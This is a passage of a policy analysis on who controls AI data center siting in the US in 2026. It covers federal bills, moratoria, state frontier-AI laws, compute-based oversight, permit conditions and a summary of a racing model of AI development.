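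The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan drafted in August, would bar any federal agency head from overriding state or local authority over data centers on non-federal land. It would also bar agencies from requiring a state or locality to give up that authority in exchange for federal data center money. The bill would stop an agency such as the FCC from extending its existing powers to local zoning.

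The bill would not apply to federal land, so a Navy lease in San Diego could go ahead. It would restrict conditions on funding for data centers, but does not clearly cover other grants, such as those for highways or broadband. States could still override their counties, and a later Congress could pass its own override.

Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania is more concerned about lawsuits. His Local Control Protection Act would restrict developers' ability to sue localities that turn them down. Developers would also have to file a binding community benefits agreement or lose federal tax incentives. Bresnahan argues that a small town now has to approve a project its residents oppose or drain its budget in court, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). Saline Township, Michigan, faced a similar choice when a developer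 sued, and it settled. But limiting lawsuits might leave a developer with no remedy even when it has a good claim, such as when a county breaks its own rules.

The House has passed one bill on the subject, which would direct states to consider federal standards for large electricity customers (Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026)). It passed on September 16, and both lead sponsors were in competitive races. State regulators would have to consider making data centers pay for the electricity they use, but could decide not to. Two weeks before the vote, Republicans disagreed about how far to go, and the committee chairman was trying to satisfy both the industry and electricity customers (Roll Call's *GOP consensus elusive on timing, scope of data centers bill* (2026)). After the vote, critics of data centers found no obvious next step in Congress (News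 From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)).

### The December 2026 permitting law

On December 3, a month after the November elections, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. According to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026), two Republican senators, including Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, and two Democratic senators developed the bill.

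The law sets tighter deadlines for federal environmental reviews and permits. It also cuts the time limit for suing over energy projects from years to 150 days (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026). Large data centers must pay for the infrastructure they need instead of passing the cost to other customers, and local governments are to get technical help in assessing projects. Liu and colleagues note that the details of both measures are still unclear.

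Data centers will probably benefit most from faster approval of transmission lines. Counties can still refuse to rezone land for a campus, but they may find it harder to stop a power line that crosses their territory to serve a campus elsewhere.

### How likely is a general override?

There is perhaps less than a one-in-ten chance that the federal government will broadly override local zoning for data centers in the next two years. The best evidence is the December law, which left the main local veto in place even though the bill was about speeding up construction, had bipartisan support and came under a president who wanted data centers. An override would need most of the same votes in the Senate, and it would contradict the administration's framework.

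The elections made Congress less likely to override state and local restrictions. Democrats who campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers won governorships in at least nine states, according to Liu and colleagues. Voters passed at least 17 outright local bans. In a September Pew Research Center survey, about three in five Americans said they would not want a new data center in their community. Representatives from competitive districts have little to gain by voting to take away a veto that their constituents have just used.

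The industry does have a growing reason to ask for an override. Data Center Watch, a monitoring group, counted at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, that community opposition helped block or delay in the first half of 2026. If several large states froze construction at the same time, companies could no longer just move to the next county, and Congress might see the refusals as a national problem. Neither the December 2025 order nor the March 2026 framework would stop Congress from acting.

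Narrower measures are more plausible. The administration can lease more federal land without asking Congress, and FERC can still take up Wright's national rule. Congress might set deadlines for local decisions, or allow an override only for projects the president considers vital to national security. That exception could grow quickly, because the July 2025 order already describes AI data centers in general as essential to national security.

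## What a siting veto can do for AI safety

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt AI data center construction nationwide until Congress regulates AI. Their bill uses the halt to gain control over the technology, whereas county moratoria cite noise, water and power. Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

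### The moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would pause all construction and upgrades of AI data centers from the day it became law. It has no exemption for projects under way, so work on a half-built 500 MW campus would have to stop. Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium over a similar omission.

The bill would count a site as an AI data center if anyone used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count any site that could draw more than 20 MW and had either liquid cooling or enough power to supply 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that ordinary cloud and corporate data centers have these features too, so the pause would also stop some that have little to do with advanced AI.

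Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things
- government policy prevents AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in AI companies' wealth
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs
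- affected communities can approve or reject a data center

A later Congress could end the moratorium with an ordinary law that met none of these conditions, so they are best understood as the sponsors' opening terms. The condition about communities matters most for who holds the veto, because it would put a community veto into federal law. It would probably end West Virginia's override of its counties. But the bill does not define a community, so it is unclear whether the veto would belong to a county, a town or the people living next to the site.

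The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover labor and subsidies as well as safety, so probably no country would qualify at first. The ban partly answers the objection that companies would build abroad, though it would not shut down chips already running there.

The bill provides little AI safety oversight during the pause. The Energy Secretary would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center and could inspect sites and subpoena records. The reports would have to cover eleven subjects, including noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not which AI models a site trains or how much computing it uses to train them.

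The sponsors' findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But the experts they quote asked for remedies other than a data center moratorium. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, called for a ban on superintelligence. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported slowing down if other countries did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but companies could keep training models in their existing data centers.

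### The superintelligence bill

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets AI systems directly. It would prohibit systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An earlier summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That version would prohibit many more systems.

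The bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, AI companies would need a federal charter. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

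The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors have said today's models can already do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. This seems a fair reading. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill anyway, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

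This bill would apply wherever in the country a company trained its model. The new department would still have to find out who was training what, and because its main threshold is an amount of computing, it would need information about data centers even though it did not decide where they go.

### Why safety regulators look at computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for regulating AI through computing power. An AI company needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone with access to data or an algorithm can copy it almost for free. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find them, count them and deny them to a buyer. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so governments have few places to check.

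A government could use this to learn who is able to train the most powerful models, direct chips toward uses it favors, or cut off a company that breaks safety rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

A 500 MW campus would interest a safety regulator because, by a rough calculation, a training run there could pass 10^25 operations in about two days. Suppose half of the campus's electricity runs the computers, and each AI chip, with its share of the server, takes 1.4 kilowatts. The campus would then hold about 180,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 35% of that. Newer chips would reach 10^25 operations sooner.

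Later researchers have studied how an outsider could check what a data center is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods. Satellite images and energy monitoring can reveal a large data center that a government has not declared. Detecting a forbidden training run is harder, and methods include inspections and chips that report on their own use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance by combining security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. But engineers had not yet built or tested much of the technology.

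### What a siting decision leaves out

A county board voting on a data center campus learns about its size, power demand, generators and traffic. It usually does not learn which model will be trained there, and it may not even learn which company will train it. The developer may be a property company that rents the building to one or more AI companies, and a new tenant can move in without a new zoning vote. In Tucker County, West Virginia, the developer withheld even the number of turbines from the public.

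The board also learns nothing about how an AI company tests its models. Engineers can test a model from an office in another state, and the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model that failed a test, come long after the building opens. By then the data center's developer generally has a vested right to use the site.

Refusing a new campus also does not restrict existing ones. By the same rough calculation, a 20 MW site could perform 10^25 operations in about 46 days. New York's pause does not apply to a site that small, and many larger data centers are already running. If fewer new sites are built, AI companies can pay more for space in existing buildings. They would probably outbid ordinary cloud customers, so a shortage might affect hospitals and retailers before it affected the most advanced AI.

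Better algorithms weaken the veto further. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, oppose a domestic ban on data centers. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. They conclude that existing data centers will be able to run ever more powerful models. The comparison probably overstates what better algorithms can achieve alone, because some of the savings came from better chips and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Still, a limit on buildings would allow more powerful AI each year unless someone kept tightening it.

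### Laws that follow the AI company

Several states have instead regulated the companies that train the most advanced models, known as frontier AI developers.

| Measure | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
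| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary |

None of these measures depends on where a data center is located. A California company that trains its model in Texas must still follow SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

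The accord is President Trump's agreement with AI companies, signed on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the December deadline, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, so the companies' main reasons to comply are public pressure and fear of stricter rules.

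The state laws regulate the right companies, but their penalties are fairly small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. A county that blocks a campus worth billions of dollars can cost an AI company far more than that, but the county has no say over how the company trains or tests its models.

SB 53 also bars California cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a job the legislature decided the state should do. A county therefore probably could not use a data center permit for that purpose, though it can still refuse a data center over noise or traffic.

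### How the levels compare as overseers of AI safety

| | County or city | State | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Site plans, traffic, expected power demand | Permits and utility contracts, plus incident reports from AI companies in a few states | Could combine model tests, chip sales and intelligence |
| Expertise | Land-use planners | Utility and environmental regulators, few AI specialists | Weapons scientists and security agencies, some AI specialists |
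| Incentive | Local taxes against local nuisance | Jobs and tax revenue against voters' concerns | National safety, but also beating China |
| Leverage | One site, mostly before approval | Every site in the state and companies that do business there | Every site in the country, chip exports, federal contracts |
| Correcting a mistake | Easy to undo a refusal, hard to undo an approval | A new law, or letting a pause expire | Slow, and the mistake applies everywhere |

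The federal government has the clearest advantages in information and expertise. Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge. A U.S. Senate bill would create a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The program would include classified tests and independent assessments, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. It would examine models regardless of where companies trained them.

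The federal government's incentives are its main weakness. In September Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The Energy Department has also offered four of its own sites for data centers, so the agency that would test the models is helping to build the places where they are trained. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over nuclear power until Congress split it up.

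States are in between. They have passed the binding laws in the table above, while Congress has passed no equivalent, and an AI company cannot easily ignore the largest states. But most states know little about AI models, and a state that wants a campus may be reluctant to ask hard questions of the company that will use it.

A county has almost no reason to weigh AI risk, because most victims of a dangerous model would probably live elsewhere. If it refuses a data center, it loses all the tax revenue but gets only a tiny share of any safety benefit. The main advantage of letting counties decide is that a mistaken refusal does little lasting damage, because the next county board can vote again or another county can accept the project. A mistaken federal decision would do more harm, especially if Congress had also barred the states from acting, as it did with nuclear safety.

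### Should safety advocates support local vetoes?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what a siting veto can do for safety. An opinion article in The Guardian (2026) presents local resistance as a way to force governments to adopt safety rules. It argues that the movement is about whether ordinary people have a say in fundamental decisions, and that critics mistake this for nimbyism, opposition to any development near one's home. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls opposition to data centers "just a starting point" for getting states to regulate AI.

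The best argument for local vetoes is that they could give governments more time to write rules and researchers more time to make AI models safe. AI companies are spending huge sums on new data centers because they expect more computing to produce better models, so refusals that slow construction could also slow AI progress. Even a delay of a few months could matter if the technology is advancing quickly. However, it is not clear that refusals reduce total construction, since many projects can move elsewhere.

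Vetoes also give the public something to bargain with. An AI company that needs dozens of sites has a reason to accept safety rules if that would calm its opponents. A single county can trade its approval for road repairs or quieter generators, but safety rules have to come from a state or Congress. The Sanders moratorium tries to solve this by blocking new data centers nationwide until safety rules are in place. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a national pause partly because developers move to neighboring places with weaker protections, as one did after opposition in Memphis.

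Local vetoes might be most valuable if the federal government came under the industry's control. A company can lobby one agency or one president much more easily than several hundred county boards. But a state legislature can take the veto away from counties, as West Virginia's did. And the veto would protect the public from unsafe AI only if local boards used it for that purpose.

Governments that have adopted data center moratoria have not so far done so for AI safety, judging by their official reasons. Tech Policy Press' *The real race for an AI moratorium* makes the campaigners' case on similar local grounds, including a 600% rise in car crashes in a small town near a Meta data center in Louisiana. One participant in *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought that opponents of data centers and opponents of AI are overlapping but somewhat distinct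 groups.

Some safety advocates worry that local complaints about data centers do not match the risks from AI. The writer Andy Masley thinks the backlash is a good opportunity to get more people to think seriously about AI, but he doubts that it will help safety on its own and objects to the misleading statistics behind much of it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a March 2026 post, argues that advocates should save their political capital, explain threats such as new biological weapons to legislators, and build a nonpartisan coalition for safety rules and monitoring.

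Leahy and Alfour's main objection is that a national ban on construction would be "unilateral disarmament" because China would have no reason to stop. They prefer an international ban on superintelligence that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, with inspections to verify it. Their objection to the Sanders bill is serious, but it is less relevant to a single county, whose refusal hardly changes how much is built nationally.

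Vetoes could also make AI companies harder to oversee. If a company moves a refused project to a military base, state officials lose much of their access to it, but federal officials keep theirs. If it moves the project abroad, American inspectors and courts may lose access too. A company might also train one model across several smaller sites, which are harder to find and count than one 500 MW campus. Large, visible campuses help safety regulators, so blocking them could weaken the case for regulating AI through its chips.

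Commentators on the left who distrust AI companies have similar doubts about moratoria. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking construction "a tempting shortcut" and argues for democratic oversight of how AI develops. Turner Lee and West of Brookings also favor other ways of holding companies accountable in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. On balance, a county veto is a weak safety measure by itself. A state or national pause has a better chance of helping, because the legislature that imposes it can also write the safety rules needed to lift it.

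### A state permit that requires reports on training

A state could also approve a data center on conditions. For example, it could let the 500 MW campus go ahead if the operator reports every training run above 10^26 operations, names the AI company responsible and admits inspectors. By the same rough calculation, the campus could perform that many operations in less than three weeks, so the reporting requirement would apply often.

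The legislature would probably need to pass a new law before a state agency could demand information about AI models. An air agency can consider only emissions, and a utility commission mostly considers rates and reliability, so neither has that power now. In a state that follows Dillon's Rule, a county would have even less authority.

Current federal law would probably allow the condition. No federal statute regulates large training runs or stops states from asking about them. The Justice Department's AI task force could sue. Because an executive order alone cannot preempt a state law, the task force might argue that the state was burdening interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that affected how farmers in other states raised pigs. A condition on a campus within the state should be easier to defend.

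The AI company might also claim that the state was forcing it to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. A confidential report on the amount of computing is much closer to ordinary business reporting, but a requirement to publish opinions about a model's dangers would be more vulnerable to this claim.

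Congress could change this. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a House bill, would temporarily preempt certain state laws that restrict AI models in interstate commerce. The White House framework would let states keep making siting decisions but not regulate AI development. The more a permit condition deals with the model instead of the site, the less likely it would be to survive preemption.

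| Condition on the permit | Under current federal law | If Congress barred states from regulating AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number of AI chips and the power they use | Probably valid | Probably valid, as a rule about the site |
| Report each training run above 10^26 operations | Probably valid | Doubtful |
| Give the state the results of safety tests | Probably valid if the reports stay confidential | Probably invalid |
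| Get state approval before each large training run | Uncertain | Almost certainly invalid |

Congress might also replace the states' rules with its own. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. If Congress set up a national system for reporting training runs, a state's separate system would be harder to defend but less necessary.

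Even a valid condition would have gaps. The operator might not know what its tenants were training, so the state would have to require tenants to report too. A company could split a training run among several campuses to keep each below the threshold, unless the state counted the whole run. The condition would also apply only to new or expanded sites, and a company could avoid it by training in another state.

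A law like SB 53 avoids most of these problems because it applies to the company wherever it builds. Permit conditions would work better as a supplement to such a law. The state could require AI companies by statute to report their training runs, and make chip counts and access for inspectors conditions of the permit. Inspectors could then compare a company's reports with the number of chips on the site and the electricity they used, which would make it harder to hide a large run. This might be especially useful in Illinois, where outside auditors will need ways to check what companies tell them.

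## Racing between companies, states and countries

A state that attaches safety conditions to a data center permit may lose the data center to a state that does not. How often this happens depends on competition among states for investment, among AI companies for computing capacity, and between the United States and China. Politicians tend to group all three together as "the AI race".

Only some of this competition is racing in the sense that worries safety researchers, where each party cuts caution because it fears a rival will get ahead. An AI company that shortens its safety tests to release a model first is racing in this sense, but a state that waives sales tax to win a data center is only bidding, unless it also drops rules that protect the public.

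### States bidding for campuses

Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives for data centers, according to McWard (2026), an energy specialist at the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts 40 states with subsidies, perhaps because it includes breaks such as special utility rates. The most common incentive exempts building materials and computer equipment from sales tax, which is worth a great deal to data centers full of AI chips. Texas and Virginia each give up more than $1 billion a year in tax revenue.

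Data centers bring few permanent jobs in return. McWard estimates up to 1,500 jobs during construction and 10 to 20 afterwards. Local governments gain more than states because they collect property tax. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical three-building complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of its $33.6 million property tax bill and collect the rest. Georgia's state government gave up $474.2 million in tax revenue on data centers in fiscal 2025.

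The Georgia evaluation estimated that 70% of the state's data centers would exist without the exemption. An earlier Georgia analysis, which relied on a Virginia study, had assumed that only 10% of construction would have happened without it. A broker at the real estate company JLL told Fortune (2025) that a state without incentives is often a "nonstarter" for the largest companies, which is closer to the earlier view. Both views could be partly right, because an exemption can determine which state gets a data center without changing how many are built. In that case, each state has a reason to keep its exemption, even though the states together would save money if they all dropped theirs.

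Some states are trying to stop competing for data centers with subsidies. In 2026 legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict the subsidies, and eight states passed one, but only Maine repealed all of its tax subsidies. Governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused theirs. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told E&E News that changing the rules midway makes a state a less viable market.

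A developer's threat to build elsewhere works best on officials who want the project. If they want it gone, as Miklian points out, the developer's departure gives them what they want. The threat therefore matters little to a county with a moratorium, but more to a legislature that wants the campus and also wants to know which models the company trains there. Competition between states probably does more to discourage safety conditions than to discourage refusals.

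### Companies competing for capacity

OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. If a company's computing power is growing fourfold a year, a six-month delay to all of its new capacity would leave it with about half the computing power it had planned.

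Refusals hurt newcomers more than the largest operators. The largest operators keep land in several places and have local lawyers and utility contacts ready, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), an article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts. A newcomer with one site and no track record has no such backup. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and widespread refusals could raise that share further. Fewer competitors might mean less racing but would also concentrate power over AI.

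### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

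A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain equals the expected added risk, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning less when capability matters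 more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The chance of disaster is lowest when the teams know nothing. When they know everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

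Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is a limited guide to data centers because it includes no governments or buildings, so a siting delay can only be represented as a loss of capability. A delay that affected every team equally would leave the gaps between them unchanged, but one that affected only the leader would shrink its lead and give it a reason to cut back on safety. Blocking a data center could therefore, in principle, make the race more dangerous.

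The model also has a single finish line, while real companies release one AI system after another and a government can step in between releases. The teams in the model choose their own safety level, whereas a law could set a minimum.

If a state required companies to report their training runs as a permit condition and then published the reports, rivals would learn how close they were to one another, which raises the risk in most versions of the model. This is an argument for giving the reports to inspectors in confidence. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and that trust would also reduce the danger.

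### Where the veto sits

A simple calculation shows why it matters which government can refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has ten candidate counties and each refuses independently with probability 0.7. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the developer has about a 97% chance of finding a site.

Suppose the ten counties are split evenly between two states, each of which refuses with probability 0.5. Each state then provides a site with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5), about 0.42, and the chance that at least one does is about 66%. If a single national approval, also with probability 0.5, applies to all ten counties instead, the chance of getting a site is 0.5 × 0.97, about 49%.

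This suggests that a county veto only moves projects around, while a higher-level veto stops them. But the result depends on counties deciding independently, and refusals spread from place to place. Suppose that national opinion is hostile half the time, and that each county refuses with probability 0.95 when it is hostile and 0.45 when it is not, so the average is still 0.7. In the extreme case, all ten counties make the same decision. The table gives the developer's chance of finding a site in each case, assuming that national opinion does not affect the state and federal decisions.

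| Who can refuse | Counties independent | Counties share a mood | Counties all decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties only | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Counties and two states | 66% | 48% | 23% |
| Counties and one national body | 49% | 35% | 15% |

If Washington alone decided, the project would go ahead half the time. Counties deciding independently would allow it much more often, but counties that all decide alike would be stricter. Ten like-minded counties can therefore amount to a national ban that nobody voted for. Such a ban is also harder to lift than a federal one, because no single body could offer to end it in return for safety rules.

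A developer can usually consider more than ten counties, and with 50 candidates the chance that at least one accepts in the shared-mood case rises from 70% to 96%. But a large AI company wants several campuses, and the chance that at least three of ten independent counties accept is only about 62%.

Real counties probably most resemble the shared-mood case, since the November 2026 ballot measures went almost entirely one way, though council votes were more mixed. States may not decide independently either. New York and Texas, which split over fracking, both paused data center projects in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott's pause in Texas was meant to ensure compliance.

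### How much investment refusals hold up

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* contains the most quoted estimate, that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025, though another passage on the same page gives $152 billion. The group added up the publicly disclosed values of the affected projects. The second quarter accounted for $98 billion of the year's total.

The figure combines blocked projects with delayed ones. The group's first report, which covered about two years, listed them separately, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed, according to Exponent (2025). If the same split held in 2025, opponents blocked about $44 billion and delayed the rest. Announced values are also unreliable, since a developer can announce a campus without having the money or a customer.

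The pace has picked up since then. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The group's total for the first half of the year was about $198 billion, which implies a drop to about $68 billion in the second quarter if it counted both periods the same way.

The $44 billion in blocked projects is too small to change the industry's direction. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The comparison is rough, because a project's announced value covers several years of construction and the companies' spending is worldwide.

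In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that their forecast of capacity at the largest companies' own North American data centers had changed by only about 1% over six months, and their forecast for leased ones by less than 5%. They argue that the projects stopped by local opposition are mostly speculative, with no equipment on order and no grid connection. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in showing that its forecasts are better than others, but the explanation is consistent with the long queue for power. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410,000 MW, while the state's record demand is about 85,000 MW.

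Opposition may matter more now than it did in June. Knuhtsen and colleagues supported their case by noting that moratoria had mostly been adopted in places with few data centers. But in November, Loudoun County, Virginia, the industry's largest market, voted to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Virginia restricts local moratoria, so developers may challenge the pause in court.

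Power is probably still the tighter limit. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and that some transformer parts take three to five. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open worldwide in 2025 were late, but Sightline, the research firm behind that count, had recorded only nine cancellations. If a campus has to wait years for electricity, a one-year moratorium may not delay it any further.

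These causes combined at an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developers planned two gas power plants and asked for emission limits just under the 250 tons a year that would trigger stricter federal review. State regulators found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. After more than 7,000 public comments, Oracle dropped the gas turbines from its plans in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead.

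The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Opposition slowed the project at several steps, but the pipeline caused the longest delay, and no county refused a rezoning.

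### Where refused projects go

A refused project may move to another place that accepts it, but nobody appears to have measured this displacement nationally. Miklian records whether a restricted project started construction or was cancelled, but does not follow the developer to its next site. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because a refusal that only moves a campus 50 miles does not change how much AI computing the country has.

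There are some signs that developers move projects within the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a public rejection. They then submit a changed design, go to a friendlier county, or choose old industrial sites and unincorporated land that need fewer approvals. Because the withdrawals are quiet, counts of canceled projects probably include some that went ahead under another name.

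Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that data centers are going wherever residents cannot refuse them, which would include federal land and states such as West Virginia that have overridden their counties. The Air Force's offer of land beside Tucson fits this argument, but there is no evidence that the project Tucson had rejected moved there.

Evidence of movement abroad is weaker. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026), claims that each month of delay pushes investment toward China, Europe and the Middle East, but it names no project that moved. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described the numbers as still at historic levels. Companies are still planning large data centers, but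 a worldwide total does not show whether the plans are shifting between countries.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China for AI, is a useful test of the American lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to find the number and size of the cooling units on the roofs, which indicate how much heat the computers produce and so how much power they use. Cottier and Bye estimated 286 MW of computing capacity in four buildings, three of which were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

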